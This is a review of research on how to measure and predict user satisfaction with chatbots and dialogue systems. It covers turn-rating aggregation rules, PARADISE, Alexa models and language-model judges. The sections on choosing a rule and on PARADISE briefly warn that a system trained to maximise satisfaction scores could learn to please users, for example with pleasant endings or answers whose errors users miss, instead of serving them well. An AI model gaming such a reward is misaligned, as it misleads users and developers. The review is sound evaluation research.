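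The simple peak-end formula did worse than predicting the average answer for everyone, and a version with fitted weights for the peak and the end did no better than that prediction. However, the ratings of individual moments came from a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, rather than from people. The model estimated them poorly from the transcripts. When Uno gave it a whole conversation and asked for the participant's final answers, it also did worse than predicting the average. The formula also took only the highest value as the peak, never the lowest. The study is therefore weak evidence against the peak-end rule, especially as it concerned people talking to each other and did not measure satisfaction.

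### Evidence that late moments count more

Web search closely parallels dialogue. A person working on a complicated question enters several queries in a row, and researchers can ask how satisfied they were with each query and with the whole session. In a laboratory study, *Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that satisfaction with the session tracked satisfaction with the most recent queries. In a later laboratory study, *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2019) found that session satisfaction correlated most with satisfaction with the last query.

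Both studies call this a recency effect, but memory is not the only possible cause. People usually stop searching when they have found what they need or have given up, so the last query often shows whether the search succeeded. The last turn of each railway chat likewise shows whether the chat succeeded. The traveller's 5 comes last because the assistant confirmed her booking, and she could value that confirmation highly even if she remembered every earlier reply.

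The 2018 study also found that satisfaction with a single query depended largely on the most useful document the person opened. For a question with one answer, one good page can make up for several useless ones. This suggests a maximum rule, D = max(r₁, …, rₙ), for dialogues where one success is enough, such as a request for a film to watch tonight. The opposite happened to the user who refused a $50 cab and had to pay for it anyway, because one failure cancelled out two replies rated 5.

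The 2019 study found that satisfaction with one query depended partly on the other queries in the session, which complicates every rule for combining turn ratings. A user may give a 3 out of relief after two failures or out of disappointment after two excellent answers, but the formulas count both ratings the same.

The relative weight of early and late turns also depends on the task. *Cascade or Recency* (2020) combines two hypotheses about search sessions in one set of measures. The "cascade" hypothesis gives later queries less weight because users pay less attention to them, while the recency hypothesis gives them more. The influence of each varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task, and the study recommends different settings for different types of task.

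Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found signs of a recency effect. Crowdworkers chatted with one of four social chatbots, which gave six replies per conversation. The workers marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities. The researchers used a regression to estimate how strongly the marks predicted the final rating at each of the six reply positions. Later replies generally had more weight.

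The same person gave both kinds of rating, so a difference between raters cannot explain this result, but the content of the early replies might. Every conversation began with the crowdworker typing "Hi!", and the chatbots' first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries. If these replies seemed much alike, their ratings could not predict much about the final rating, even for a crowdworker with no bias towards recent replies.

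### An experiment on when a chatbot fails

To separate the effect of timing from that of outcome, a researcher has to keep the number of failures constant and change when one of them occurs. *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) did this with 257 participants, who each had three tasks to complete with a chatbot for a fictional bank. The chatbot failed at the first, second or third task, or at none of them. When it failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the participant to rephrase it and then gave up. Half of the participants had fairly serious tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, and the other half had minor ones, such as asking about interest rates. Within each half, the task that failed was always the same one, and only its position in the order changed.

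After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they could depend on the chatbot for that kind of request. At the end, they answered similar questions about depending on it for customer service in general.

| Failure | Overall trust, serious tasks | Overall trust, minor tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 |

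Each group that met a failure also completed two tasks, so the later groups' lower trust in the chatbot was not due to completing fewer tasks. They also did not judge the failure itself more harshly, as trust in the chatbot for the failed task was between 1.0 and 1.2 wherever the failure came in the sequence. Trust recovered to between 5.0 and 6.1 on the next task if the chatbot handled it well.

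These figures also allow a rough test of the aggregation rules. The table below applies the rules to the average task ratings of the three groups that had serious tasks and a failure. The weights rise from 1 to 3.

| Failure | Reported overall trust | Mean | Rising weights | Worst and last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
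| Third task | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The mean hardly changes with the position of the failure, but reported trust falls by a full point as the failure moves later. The last rating changes far too much, and the average of the worst and last ratings is too low at every position. Rising weights come closest when the failure is second or third, but they give too high a rating when it comes first. Weights that rise more gently would fit better. The groups with minor tasks also support this, since their reported trust fell by only 0.7 between the first and third positions. The comparison uses group averages and a final question about customer service in general, so it cannot determine exact weights. It does show that neither equal weights nor the final rating alone can account for the answers.

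Følstad and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a recent failure is easier to recall when the final questions appear. The other is that tasks that go well after an early failure may repair trust by showing that the chatbot is competent. A survey sent a week later could help distinguish the two, because the recency effect should have faded by then, while the repaired trust might remain. In their review of the psychology, Smith and colleagues note that recency effects are stronger when people give their judgement without delay, so recency is most likely to affect ratings when the survey appears as soon as the chat closes.

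The experiment measured trust, which is related to satisfaction but not the same. A person might be satisfied that two of three requests went well but still not want to depend on the chatbot for a fourth. The participants also had no money at stake, which may be why serious and minor tasks gave such similar results. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that order matters, because the researchers randomly assigned the position of the failure.

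### The ConvSearch study

The most detailed comparison of turn and dialogue ratings suggests, by contrast, that early turns matter more to the dialogue rating. It comes from the search study by Chu and colleagues, whose ConvSearch collection contains 1,131 dialogues in Chinese.

The 51 users and 25 human agents came from a university, and the study ran for 45 days. An available agent took each question and had to look for the answer on search engines and similar sites instead of relying on their own knowledge. Only the user could end the dialogue. All ratings ran from 0 to 4.

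Nine outsiders, working in groups of three, also rated turns and whole dialogues. They read each dialogue in full before rating it and tried to take the user's point of view. The table compares the median of each group's unrevised ratings with the user's own rating.

| | Whole dialogues | Single turns |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade as the user | 33% | 39% |
| Average distance from the user's grade | 0.93 points | 0.84 points |
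| Same grade when 3 and 4 count as one | 62% | 68% |
| Same preference as the user between two items | 71% | 74% |

Outside raters' scores were slightly closer to users' own scores for single turns than for whole dialogues. Much of the disagreement was over whether something was "satisfactory" (3) or "highly satisfactory" (4), so agreement improved a lot when the researchers merged those grades.

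Discussion made the outside annotators agree more with each other but no more with the users. The annotators revised their ratings twice, then met to settle the remaining differences in their whole-dialogue ratings. Their κ for those ratings rose from −0.13 to 0.96, but they shared the user's preference between two dialogues in 71% of cases both before and after the process. High agreement after such meetings shows that annotators reached a consensus, which may not match the user's opinion.

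Chu and colleagues also examined 33 dialogues in which the user's rating and the outsiders' rating differed by at least two points. The user's rating was lower in 29 of them. The most common complaint was that the agent's answers were too short to be useful (8 dialogues). Other complaints were that the answers were too long (3) or came too slowly (2). In another 8 dialogues, the user gave no reason. Outsiders had little way of noticing some of these problems, such as slow replies, because they read the finished transcript without having to wait for each answer.

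The researchers repeated their test of picking the better-rated of two dialogues, this time using the outsiders' turn ratings. They also compared weighting all turns equally with weighting them by position.

| Source of the turn ratings | Equal weights | Weights by position |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 0.866 | 0.878 |
| Outsiders | 0.665 | 0.680 |

Each figure is the share of pairs that a method got right. All the methods based on outsiders' turn ratings scored between about 0.65 and 0.70, with small differences depending on how the researchers merged several outsiders' ratings or several consecutive messages. The highest score in that range came from a model that also uses whether the user carried on or stopped. The outsiders' ratings of the whole dialogue scored 0.65 at first and 0.69 after discussion, so asking them for an overall judgement gave no clear advantage over averaging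 their turn ratings.

Using the user's own turn ratings instead of outsiders' ratings improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points, whereas weighting turns by their position in the dialogue improved it by one to two points. A developer with a limited budget would do better to collect ratings from real users than to search for the ideal weights.

In a separate analysis of the weights, Chu and colleagues found that predictions improved when early turns counted for more, and they concluded that users focus on the first turns when judging a dialogue. That analysis appears to use the outsiders' turn ratings, because they attribute low scores in its results to the unreliability of third-party assessors. If so, it shows which of the outsiders' ratings best predict the user's verdict. The outsiders may have judged opening answers more accurately than later ones, which depend more on what the user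 already knows.

The structure of the dialogues could also make early turns matter more. People usually ask their main question first, so the first answer addresses it and later answers deal with follow-ups. In the railway chats, the main request stayed unresolved until the end. It could therefore be right to give early turns more weight in short question-and-answer dialogues and late turns more weight in tasks that end in success or failure, although no study here has compared the two kinds directly.

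The 0.87 for users' own ratings is probably too high for most other settings because, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, rating the turns first encourages users to refer back to those ratings. A commuter who has just rated five turns 5, 4, 3, 1 and 2 might give the whole chat a 3 to be consistent, even though he would have given it a 1 if the railway had asked only about the whole chat. This habit would raise the overall accuracy and favour the mean over the other rules.

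### What no single turn contains

A rule for combining turn ratings works only if those ratings contain the information needed for an overall score. Siro and colleagues' study of film recommendations suggests that some of this information is found only in the dialogue as a whole. Crowdworkers rated two aspects of selected replies and four aspects of the whole conversation, then gave their overall impression. The last column shows the Pearson correlation of each aspect with that impression.

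| Aspect | Level | What the worker judged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Turn | Whether the reply is appropriate and meets the user's interest | 0.56 |
| Interestingness | Turn | Whether the system makes conversation while presenting facts | 0.36 |
| Understanding | Dialogue | Whether the system understands and fulfils the request | 0.79 |
| Task completion | Dialogue | Whether the user finally accepts a suggestion | 0.83 |
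| Interest arousal | Dialogue | Whether the system tries to interest the user in something unfamiliar | 0.83 |
| Efficiency | Dialogue | Whether a suitable suggestion comes within three exchanges | 0.57 |

Efficiency is the clearest example of a quality that raters cannot judge from a single turn. An excellent suggestion in the sixth exchange can still be rated 5, but the dialogue has failed the three-exchange test. Task completion depends on what the user finally accepts, so a rater who stops at a promising suggestion halfway through cannot know whether the task was completed.

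Siro and colleagues measured how much of the variation in overall impressions each group of aspects explained. The two turn-level aspects together explained 58%, the four dialogue-level aspects explained 83%, and all six explained 84%. The turn ratings therefore added very little to the dialogue ratings.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to turn ratings. Workers rated only three replies per dialogue, so the other replies could affect the overall impression without appearing in the turn data. They also answered the dialogue-level questions together with the question about overall impression, and a general feeling that the chat went well could have raised all of those answers.

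Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023) found similar results in a larger study, *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*. They extended the material from 40 dialogues to 200 and also asked workers how satisfying each selected reply was. Models predicted overall satisfaction better from the dialogue aspects than from these turn-level ratings. However, the individual correlations were lower than in the smaller study. The rank correlation between interest arousal and overall satisfaction fell from 0.79 to 0.62, so the figures from the 40 dialogues are probably too high.

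In the first study, workers also commented on qualities that depend on several turns. Some disliked a system that kept repeating its suggestions, although a suggestion can be good the first time. About 11% of the comments mentioned success at the end, such as a good film after several failed suggestions. Success in the final turn also affected the overall ratings more than success in earlier turns, which fits the results from web search. These comments and ratings again came from outsiders rather than users.

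Efficiency and task completion distinguish the two railway chats, although both have a mean rating of 3.0. The traveller's chat completed the task but was inefficient, since the right trains appeared only in the fourth reply. The commuter's chat was efficient, with three quick and accurate replies, but did not complete the task. Recording both aspects gives the railway more information than the mean alone.

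Smith and colleagues found that the better way to compare chatbots, turn by turn or over whole conversations, depends on how the chatbots differ. In one method, crowdworkers chose between two chatbots' replies at every turn, and in another they read two whole conversations and chose the better speaker. A chatbot with extra dialogue training won 93% of conversations on preference against one without it when workers judged turn by turn, but only 70% when they compared whole conversations. Replies that make no sense in context are easy to spot one at a time. When two chatbots differed only in size, the larger one won 49% turn by turn and 56% on whole conversations. That difference is small, but it fits the idea that some faults become noticeable only over several turns.

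The trained chatbot's 93% share also depends on the aggregation rule. Smith and colleagues used a "winner-takes-all" rule, which gives each conversation to the chatbot that won more of its turns. When they counted turns instead, the share was 82%. Winner-takes-all removes some of the random variation between turns, which makes a consistent lead easier to see but also makes it look larger. A chatbot that narrowly wins every conversation scores 100%, even though users might barely notice the difference.

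### Choosing a rule

How to combine turn ratings depends first on whether they are local or cumulative. If they are cumulative, the final rating is the natural dialogue score, because averaging would count the early replies repeatedly. The expert's Interaction Quality scores for the traveller's chat were 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so her overall score should be the final 4 rather than the mean of 3.4.

For local ratings, the mean is a sensible default. It is easy to explain and uses every rating, and in ConvSearch it came within about a point of the position-based weights. But it ignores the order of the ratings, so a dialogue that improves can score the same as one that gets worse. For bookings, repairs and other tasks with one clear outcome, a developer should report task completion next to the mean, or use weights that rise gently over the dialogue. The last rating alone is too crude, and a system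 trained on it could learn to produce pleasant endings instead of good service.

If one failure can ruin the whole dialogue, as with an unwanted charge to a customer's card, the minimum turn rating is useful for flagging chats for a person to read. It makes a poor average score, though, because it falls as chats get longer. If one success is enough, as with a film recommendation, the maximum may suit better. When an assistant handles unrelated requests in one session, each request needs its own score before the scores are combined. Otherwise, weighting later turns more heavily would give the last request the most influence.

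Any of these choices is a guess until the developer checks it against real overall ratings. A few hundred users who rate both the replies and the whole chat are enough for a first test. The developer can choose the rule on half of the dialogues and test it on the other half, counting how often it correctly predicts which of a user's chats that user preferred. A complicated rule should replace the mean only if it predicts better on the second half. If the railway mainly wants to know how satisfied its customers were with their chats, it can ask them that one question, which takes less of their time than rating five replies.

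## Predicting satisfaction from the dialogue log

A company's logs contain every conversation, but only some users rate theirs. Satisfaction estimation means predicting a rating from the log instead of asking the user for it. A model learns from rated dialogues which events go with high and low ratings, and the company then applies it to the unrated ones. The railway could use one prediction per chat to estimate its average rating for the month, or a prediction after every reply to alert staff when a chat is going badly.

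### PARADISE

PARADISE, the method Walker and colleagues proposed in 1997, predicts one satisfaction score per dialogue. It weighs success at the task against what the dialogue cost the user:

Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here κ measures task success as chance-corrected agreement with an answer key. Each c is a cost, such as the number of turns or the time taken. N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), so that the weights for seconds and turns are comparable. A linear regression on dialogues whose users filled in a survey finds the weights α, w₁, w₂ and so on that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the survey scores.

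Suppose the railway has done this and obtained weights of 0.4 for task success, 0.2 for the number of replies and 0.3 for the number of times the user had to correct the system. The invented numbers below describe the traveller, who got her ticket after two corrections, and the commuter, whose renewal failed at payment.

| | Average chat | Standard deviation | Traveller | Commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
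| Task success (κ) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Replies | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Corrections | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |

The traveller's task success is (1.0 − 0.7) / 0.2 = 1.5 standard deviations above average. Her score is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, slightly below that of an average chat. The commuter's score is −0.7. The formula therefore separates two chats that have the same mean turn rating, 3.0. The result depends heavily on the weights, though. If corrections had a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the traveller would score −0.7 and the commuter −0.5.

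PARADISE scores only finished dialogues, so it can't detect a problem while a dialogue is still in progress. It is also fitted to the ratings of particular users, and earlier work had found that its predictions carry over poorly between novices and experienced users. The Amazon researchers who built the Alexa models below avoided it partly for that reason.

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) used the method on a coding assistant in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*. Programmers worked with GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line tool, to check whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law on health data. For each requirement, the programmers rated how far they agreed with the assistant's verdict, its reasoning and the code it pointed to. Afterwards they filled in a satisfaction survey.

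The researchers measured many features of the dialogues and kept only one of any two that correlated above 0.7. They then ran the regression repeatedly, each time removing the least significant predictor, until all those left were significant. Out of 21 candidates, three survived:

Satisfaction = −0.583 × N(words per response) − 0.485 × N(given data) + 0.422 × N(proactive interaction)

"Given data" counts the turns that supplied information, and "proactive interaction" counts those in which the assistant took the initiative. The researchers concluded that users dislike long answers and information dumping and like initiative. But the weight on "given data" may instead reflect a dislike of long conversations. The label applied to 370 of the 406 turns in the collection, and its count correlated at 0.98 with the number of turns, which the researchers had dropped because of that correlation.

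Task success was the last predictor removed from the regression, and the researchers concluded that it did not predict satisfaction. However, the regression covered only 32 dialogues, too few to rule out a moderate effect. It explained 73% of the variation in satisfaction with all 21 predictors and 42% with the remaining four, so much of the initial fit was probably due to chance.

A direct comparison in the same study is more convincing. Participants' average agreement with the assistant's verdicts was 3.27 out of 4, but the assistant's F-score against two experts' verdicts was only 0.38. In one case it cited the code for resetting a password as proof that the program had a procedure for creating one, and the participant strongly agreed. Users can't mark down an error they haven't noticed, so a model trained on their ratings won't learn to detect it either. For the same reason, the researchers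 warn developers not to train an agent to maximise the formula.

### Building a dialogue rating from predicted turn ratings

PARADISE reduces a dialogue to totals and averages. The Amazon researchers instead predicted a rating for every turn and used those predictions to estimate the user's overall rating.

Bodigutla and colleagues (2019) used two separate models. They trained the turn model on 30,500 Alexa turns that annotators had scored for Response Quality. Its inputs included the speech recogniser's confidence, whether the user's next request rephrased the current one, how popular the request was among all Alexa users, and whether the reply contained a phrase such as "sorry I don't know". The best version used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.79 with the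 annotators' scores, and 0.67 for an application missing from the training data.

The dialogue model then predicted the user's own rating of the whole conversation, using the average of the predicted turn ratings as one input. Ten people supplied 1,042 overall ratings. With the average included, the model's accuracy at separating satisfied from dissatisfied dialogues rose from 68% to 79%, but its correlation with the five-point ratings rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Even the gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks, because a simple linear model had reached 73% without turn ratings, and the test set contained only about 100 dialogues.

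A plain average also fails in cases like the unwanted cab, where one bad reply outweighs two good ones. In 2020 Bodigutla and colleagues therefore trained a single network on both kinds of label and let it learn how much each turn should count. It works as follows:

1. The system converts each request and each reply into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It adds 15 other measurements, such as the seconds between requests.
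2. A recurrent network reads the turns in order, both forwards and backwards, so that its picture of each turn reflects the rest of the dialogue.
3. From this picture it predicts a Response Quality score for every turn.
4. An attention layer gives each predicted score a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network computes the weighted average.
5. The network combines this average with its summary of the whole dialogue and predicts the user's overall rating.

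During training, the network has to reduce its errors on the annotators' turn scores and on the users' dialogue ratings at the same time. The researchers expected the users' ratings to be less consistent, so they let the network learn how far to trust each kind. It minimises

L = L_t / (2σ_t²) + L_d / (2σ_d²) + log σ_t + log σ_d

where L_t and L_d are the average squared errors for turns and dialogues. The two σ values stand for the noise in each kind of label, and a larger σ makes the corresponding errors count for less. The log terms stop the network from making both values huge and ignoring its errors altogether. After training, σ_d² was 1.2 times σ_t², so an error on a dialogue rating counted about 83% as much as an equal error on a turn score.

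The table shows how well four of the models predicted users' overall ratings on dialogues from two Alexa systems.

| Model | Predicted turn ratings | Embeddings of the messages | Correlation | F-score (dissatisfied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with attention | Not used | Not used | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Gradient boosting | Plain average | Not used | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Network without attention | Not used | Used | 0.66 | 0.66 |
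| Joint network | Weighted average | Used | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Most of the rise from 0.43 to 0.70, which the paper highlights, comes from giving the network the messages themselves, as the third row shows. Learning from both kinds of label adds perhaps 0.04, and each of the two figures compared has a margin of error of 0.06.

The learned weights are also nearly equal. In one example, a user spends 12 turns trying to find out about the film *Hustlers* and where it is showing, and most of the replies are bad. Equal weights would be 0.083 each. The network gave the good replies weights between 0.073 and 0.079 and the bad ones between 0.087 and 0.090. It gives bad replies more weight, as intended, but the difference is so small that its weighted average of the predicted scores is 2.54, close to the plain mean of 2.65.

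In another example, a user asks for a table at one restaurant, then at another, and the system fails both times. The model predicts a rating of 2.3, but the user gives the dialogue a 4. Bodigutla and colleagues describe this user as generous and acknowledge that their model does not account for individual rating habits, a limit that better weights would not remove.

Several of the inputs to the turn scores compare the user's request with the next one, which limits their use in a live system. If the traveller repeats "Thursday, not Tuesday", the repetition is good evidence that the previous reply failed, but the system receives it only after she has had to repeat herself.

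### Whether the user carries on

Users reveal something about their satisfaction simply by staying or leaving. Chu and colleagues built a model of that decision for their ConvSearch dialogues. They assume that a user continues only if she still has patience and does not yet have what she needs:

P(continue after turn t) = p_t × (1 − s_t)

Here p_t is the probability that the traveller is still patient, and s_t is the probability that she is already satisfied. Suppose that after the wrong trains p_t is 0.8 and s_t is 0.05. She continues with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. After the confirmed booking, s_t has risen to 0.95, so she continues with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Someone whose patience has dropped to 0.05, with s_t at 0.2, also continues with probability 0.04. Both will almost certainly leave, one happy and the other fed up, so leaving is weak evidence of satisfaction on its own.

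The model separates the two cases using other information from the dialogue. In its best version, turn ratings and message length determine s, while message length and turn position determine p. The influence of earlier turns on s fades as the dialogue goes on, but their influence on p does not. The researchers fitted the model by maximizing the probability of the users' actual decisions to continue or stop. To score a whole dialogue, they combined the user's patience at the end with the values of s from every turn.

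The test was to pick the better-rated of a user's two dialogues. With turn ratings from outsiders, the model was right for 70.1% of pairs, compared with 64.6% for the unweighted median. The best rule that didn't model the user's decisions weighted turns by position and adjusted for dialogue length and short replies. It reached 69.6%, so modelling patience added only half a percentage point. With turn ratings from the users themselves, the model scored 86.9% and the median 86.3%, not a significant difference. A user's decision to stay or leave seems to provide some of the information missing from outsiders' ratings, but it adds little once the user has rated every turn.

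The assumption suits ConvSearch, where only the user could end the dialogue. It suits a railway's website less well, since a user there may also stop because her train has arrived.

### Inferring turn ratings from one overall rating

Overall ratings are cheaper to collect than turn ratings, so researchers have tried to infer turn ratings from them. This is difficult because many different series of turn ratings can produce the same overall rating. Suppose a user rates a five-reply chat 3 overall, and the analyst knows that this is exactly the mean of her turn ratings. Of the 3,125 possible series of five ratings from 1 to 5, 381 have a mean of 3, including the traveller's (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), the commuter's (5, 4, 3, 1, 2) and five 3s. If the overall rating equals the last turn rating instead, the other four ratings could be anything, which leaves 625 possibilities.

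No method can recover a user's turn-by-turn satisfaction from a single overall rating, but patterns may appear across many dialogues. If apologies turn up mainly in dialogues rated 1 or 2, an apology is probably a bad sign wherever it occurs. *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings* (Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues, 2010) builds on this idea with hidden Markov models. Such a model assumes that an unseen state produces each event in a sequence, and that one state follows another with a certain probability. Here the events are dialogue acts, labels for what an utterance does, such as greeting, asking a question or giving an opinion.

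The researchers grouped the training dialogues by overall rating, from 1 to 7, and trained a small model on each group. They then joined the seven models so that a dialogue could pass from one to another. For a new dialogue, the program finds the most probable path through the models' states. If the third utterance falls in a state from the model for dialogues rated 2, that utterance's predicted rating is 2.

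Greetings and simple questions occur in both good and bad dialogues, so it makes little sense to assign them to any one rating. The researchers therefore added an eighth model, trained on all dialogues. Utterances assigned to this model kept the previous rating. The researchers also retrained the models repeatedly so that common sequences would move into it.

They tested the method on typed chats between people and a system about animals, and on typed conversations in which one person listened attentively to another. One annotator supplied both the overall and the turn ratings. These are the results for how smoothly the conversation went:

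| Method | Animals: exact matches | Animals: average error | Listening: exact matches | Listening: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14% | 1.99 | 14% | 1.87 |
| Seven models, no shared model | 11% | 2.21 | 7% | 2.52 |
| Larger shared model and retraining | 20% | 1.87 | 24% | 1.59 |
| Trained on turn ratings | 28% | 1.42 | 44% | 0.80 |

Without the shared model, the method did worse than chance. The best version beat chance, but its average error on the animal chats was almost two points on a seven-point scale. For the listening conversations, the version in the last row learned from turn ratings for only 90 dialogues, yet it predicted satisfaction better than the others, which learned from overall ratings for about 1,250.

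Hara, Kitaoka and Takeda (2010), in *Estimation Method of User Satisfaction Using N-gram-based Dialog History Model*, predicted each user's single overall rating from the log of the whole session. Their 518 participants used a voice-controlled music player on their own computers. For each possible rating, the researchers modelled how likely each dialogue act was given the acts just before it, then chose the rating whose model best fitted a new log. The average F-score was 0.252, against a chance level of 0.20. Schmitt and colleagues cite this score as evidence that turn ratings can hardly be predicted from an overall rating, but it measures how well overall ratings were predicted from session logs.

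Hara and colleagues' method distinguished the 69 people who had failed to complete the task from the rest with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 87% for predicting that everyone had completed it. For the 449 people who finished and gave a rating, it predicted only 135 ratings correctly. Guessing a 4 every time would have got 155 right, although it would never have identified an unhappy user. A breakdown is clear from a log, but the log may contain little evidence of whether a user would give a 2 or a 4, even when the model has to predict only the overall rating.

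Both 2010 studies relied on dialogue acts, which may partly explain these weak results. Schmitt and colleagues compared inputs for predicting Interaction Quality in calls to the Pittsburgh bus line. They averaged recall across the five scores, so rare scores counted as much as common ones. Always guessing the most common score gives 0.20 on this measure. Dialogue acts alone reached 0.27, while measurements from the speech recogniser alone, such as its confidence and the number of rejected utterances, reached 0.61. Many of the problems in telephone calls come from the system mishearing the caller. Typed chat has no equivalent measurements, so a model has to detect problems from the text.

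### Language models as judges

A language model can rate user satisfaction from the text of a dialogue without any training on satisfaction labels. The developer gives it the conversation, a scale and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each score. In SPUR, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, the language model derives the rubric from conversations whose users were known to be satisfied or dissatisfied. A learned rubric can include criteria that a researcher might not think of, but it leaves out how individual users differ.

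Wang and colleagues tested several such judges on 6,474 replies that 90 people had received and rated. The conversations were in Chinese and were about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. All the judges used the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F-score (dissatisfied) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rubric, in the style of SPUR | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Instructions only | 0.19 | 0.17 |
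| Instructions with examples | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Rubric written for the tasks | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Rubric in the style of Prometheus, a general-purpose judge | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Copy of the same user's closest past rating | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The learned rubric had the lowest correlation of the judges, but the comparison is unfair because it output only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", which the researchers converted to a 4 or a 3. Two values cannot closely match ratings on a five-point scale. Among the judges without a memory, the rubric was the best at finding dissatisfying replies.

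The judge in the last row uses a memory built from the user's ratings in other kinds of task. To rate a travel conversation, it may draw on the same person's ratings of replies about recipes and gifts. A language model sorts the old replies by score and compares neighbouring groups to find what separated this user's 3s from her 4s, and her 4s from her 5s. It records these thresholds together with her average score and the format she prefers. The judge then checks whether a new reply passes the threshold for a 4 and, if it does, whether it also passes the one for a 5.

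A final step adjusts the scores to the user's rating habits. The program ranks all the new replies in a task by raw score, then assigns ratings in the same proportions as the user's past ratings. If 40% of those were 5s, the top 40% of the new replies get a 5. This works for analysing finished conversations but not for live alerts, because the program needs all the replies before it can rank any.

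Copying the user's rating of the closest past reply gave a correlation almost as high as the memory judge's, so much of the judge's advantage probably comes from having information about how generously each user rates. The memory judge is clearly better at finding dissatisfying replies, with an F-score of 0.37 against 0.24, so it does learn something about what displeases each user. But 0.37 is still low. If precision and recall were equal, almost two thirds of the replies it flagged would be false alarms, and it would miss almost two thirds of the dissatisfying ones.

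A stronger model helps a little. On a subset of 20 users, replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini raised the quadratic weighted kappa from 0.34 to 0.42, but the F-score only from 0.41 to 0.42. The memory mattered far more. Without it, Qwen3-8B had a kappa of 0.07 and identified almost none of the dissatisfying replies. The text of a travel plan doesn't show that a particular user wanted one half as long, so even a more capable judge needs information about the user.

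Wang and colleagues used the memory judge to build PersTurnBench, a benchmark for comparing assistants. It takes 300 points in real conversations, has each assistant write the next reply, and uses the judge to predict how the original user would have rated it. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than a middle group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The users never saw these replies. Random errors by the judge would largely cancel out over 300 replies, but a consistent bias toward one assistant's style would remain and be indistinguishable from higher satisfaction. The researchers recommend the benchmark for screening models before a study with real users.

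### The shape of the conversation

Another approach predicts satisfaction from how the conversation moves rather than from the content of the messages. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, collected about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, each with a satisfaction rating from the participant. They turned every message into an embedding and measured distances between them. If the assistant's replies lie very close together, it is probably repeating itself. A growing distance from the user's goal suggests the conversation has drifted. They also recorded how long each side took. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted the rating from these measurements alone.

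Each method had to pick the higher-rated of two conversations, using 76 people whose ratings were not used in training. Measurements of shape were right for 68.2% of pairs and a language model that read the full text for 70.0%, which is not a significant difference. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80.2%. The methods gave different answers on 38.7% of pairs, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Shape was more accurate for brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), while the language model was more accurate for accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where users more often say openly whether they are satisfied.

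Repetition was one of the clearest signs of dissatisfaction. Longer conversations also had slightly lower ratings, whereas in ConvSearch the satisfying dialogues were longer. A model trained on one collection could therefore get the relationship between length and satisfaction backwards in another. Ratings also depended on the order of good and bad moments. They were highest when a poor first reply was followed by a steady conversation, and lowest when a good first reply was followed by an erratic one. The traveller's chat resembles the first pattern and the commuter's the second.

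Some of these measurements need information that ordinary logs lack. The participants wrote down what they wanted from each conversation, and several of the distances are measured from that text. The railway would have to use the customer's first message instead, which may be as vague as "hello, I have a problem with my ticket". Accuracy also varied widely between users, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the combined model, so for some it was probably little better than chance.

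### How to test a predictor

The way researchers split their data can make a predictor look much better than it is. Both Alexa studies split their dialogues at random, so the same people could appear in the training and test data. With only ten people in the 2019 study, a model could learn that certain kinds of request come from a user who always gives 5s. It would then seem to predict satisfaction when it had only identified the user. Gooding and Grefenstette avoided this by testing on each user in turn, with a model trained only on the others.

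How to divide the data into training and test sets depends on how the railway will use the model. If it wants to score chats by new customers, it should keep every customer in the test data out of the training data. If it has regular customers who have rated earlier chats, it can train on those chats and test on the same customers' later ones, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did across tasks. It should not cite the result of this second test as evidence of how well the model predicts new customers' satisfaction.

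Turns from one dialogue also belong together in either the training set or the test set. In the bus data, neighbouring Interaction Quality scores rarely differ by more than one point, so a model trained on exchanges 11 and 13 of a call can easily predict the score for exchange 12. Schmitt and colleagues describe their test as ten-fold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest, ten times) on 3,110 exchanges. If exchanges from the same call were spread across different tenths, their results overstate performance on new calls.

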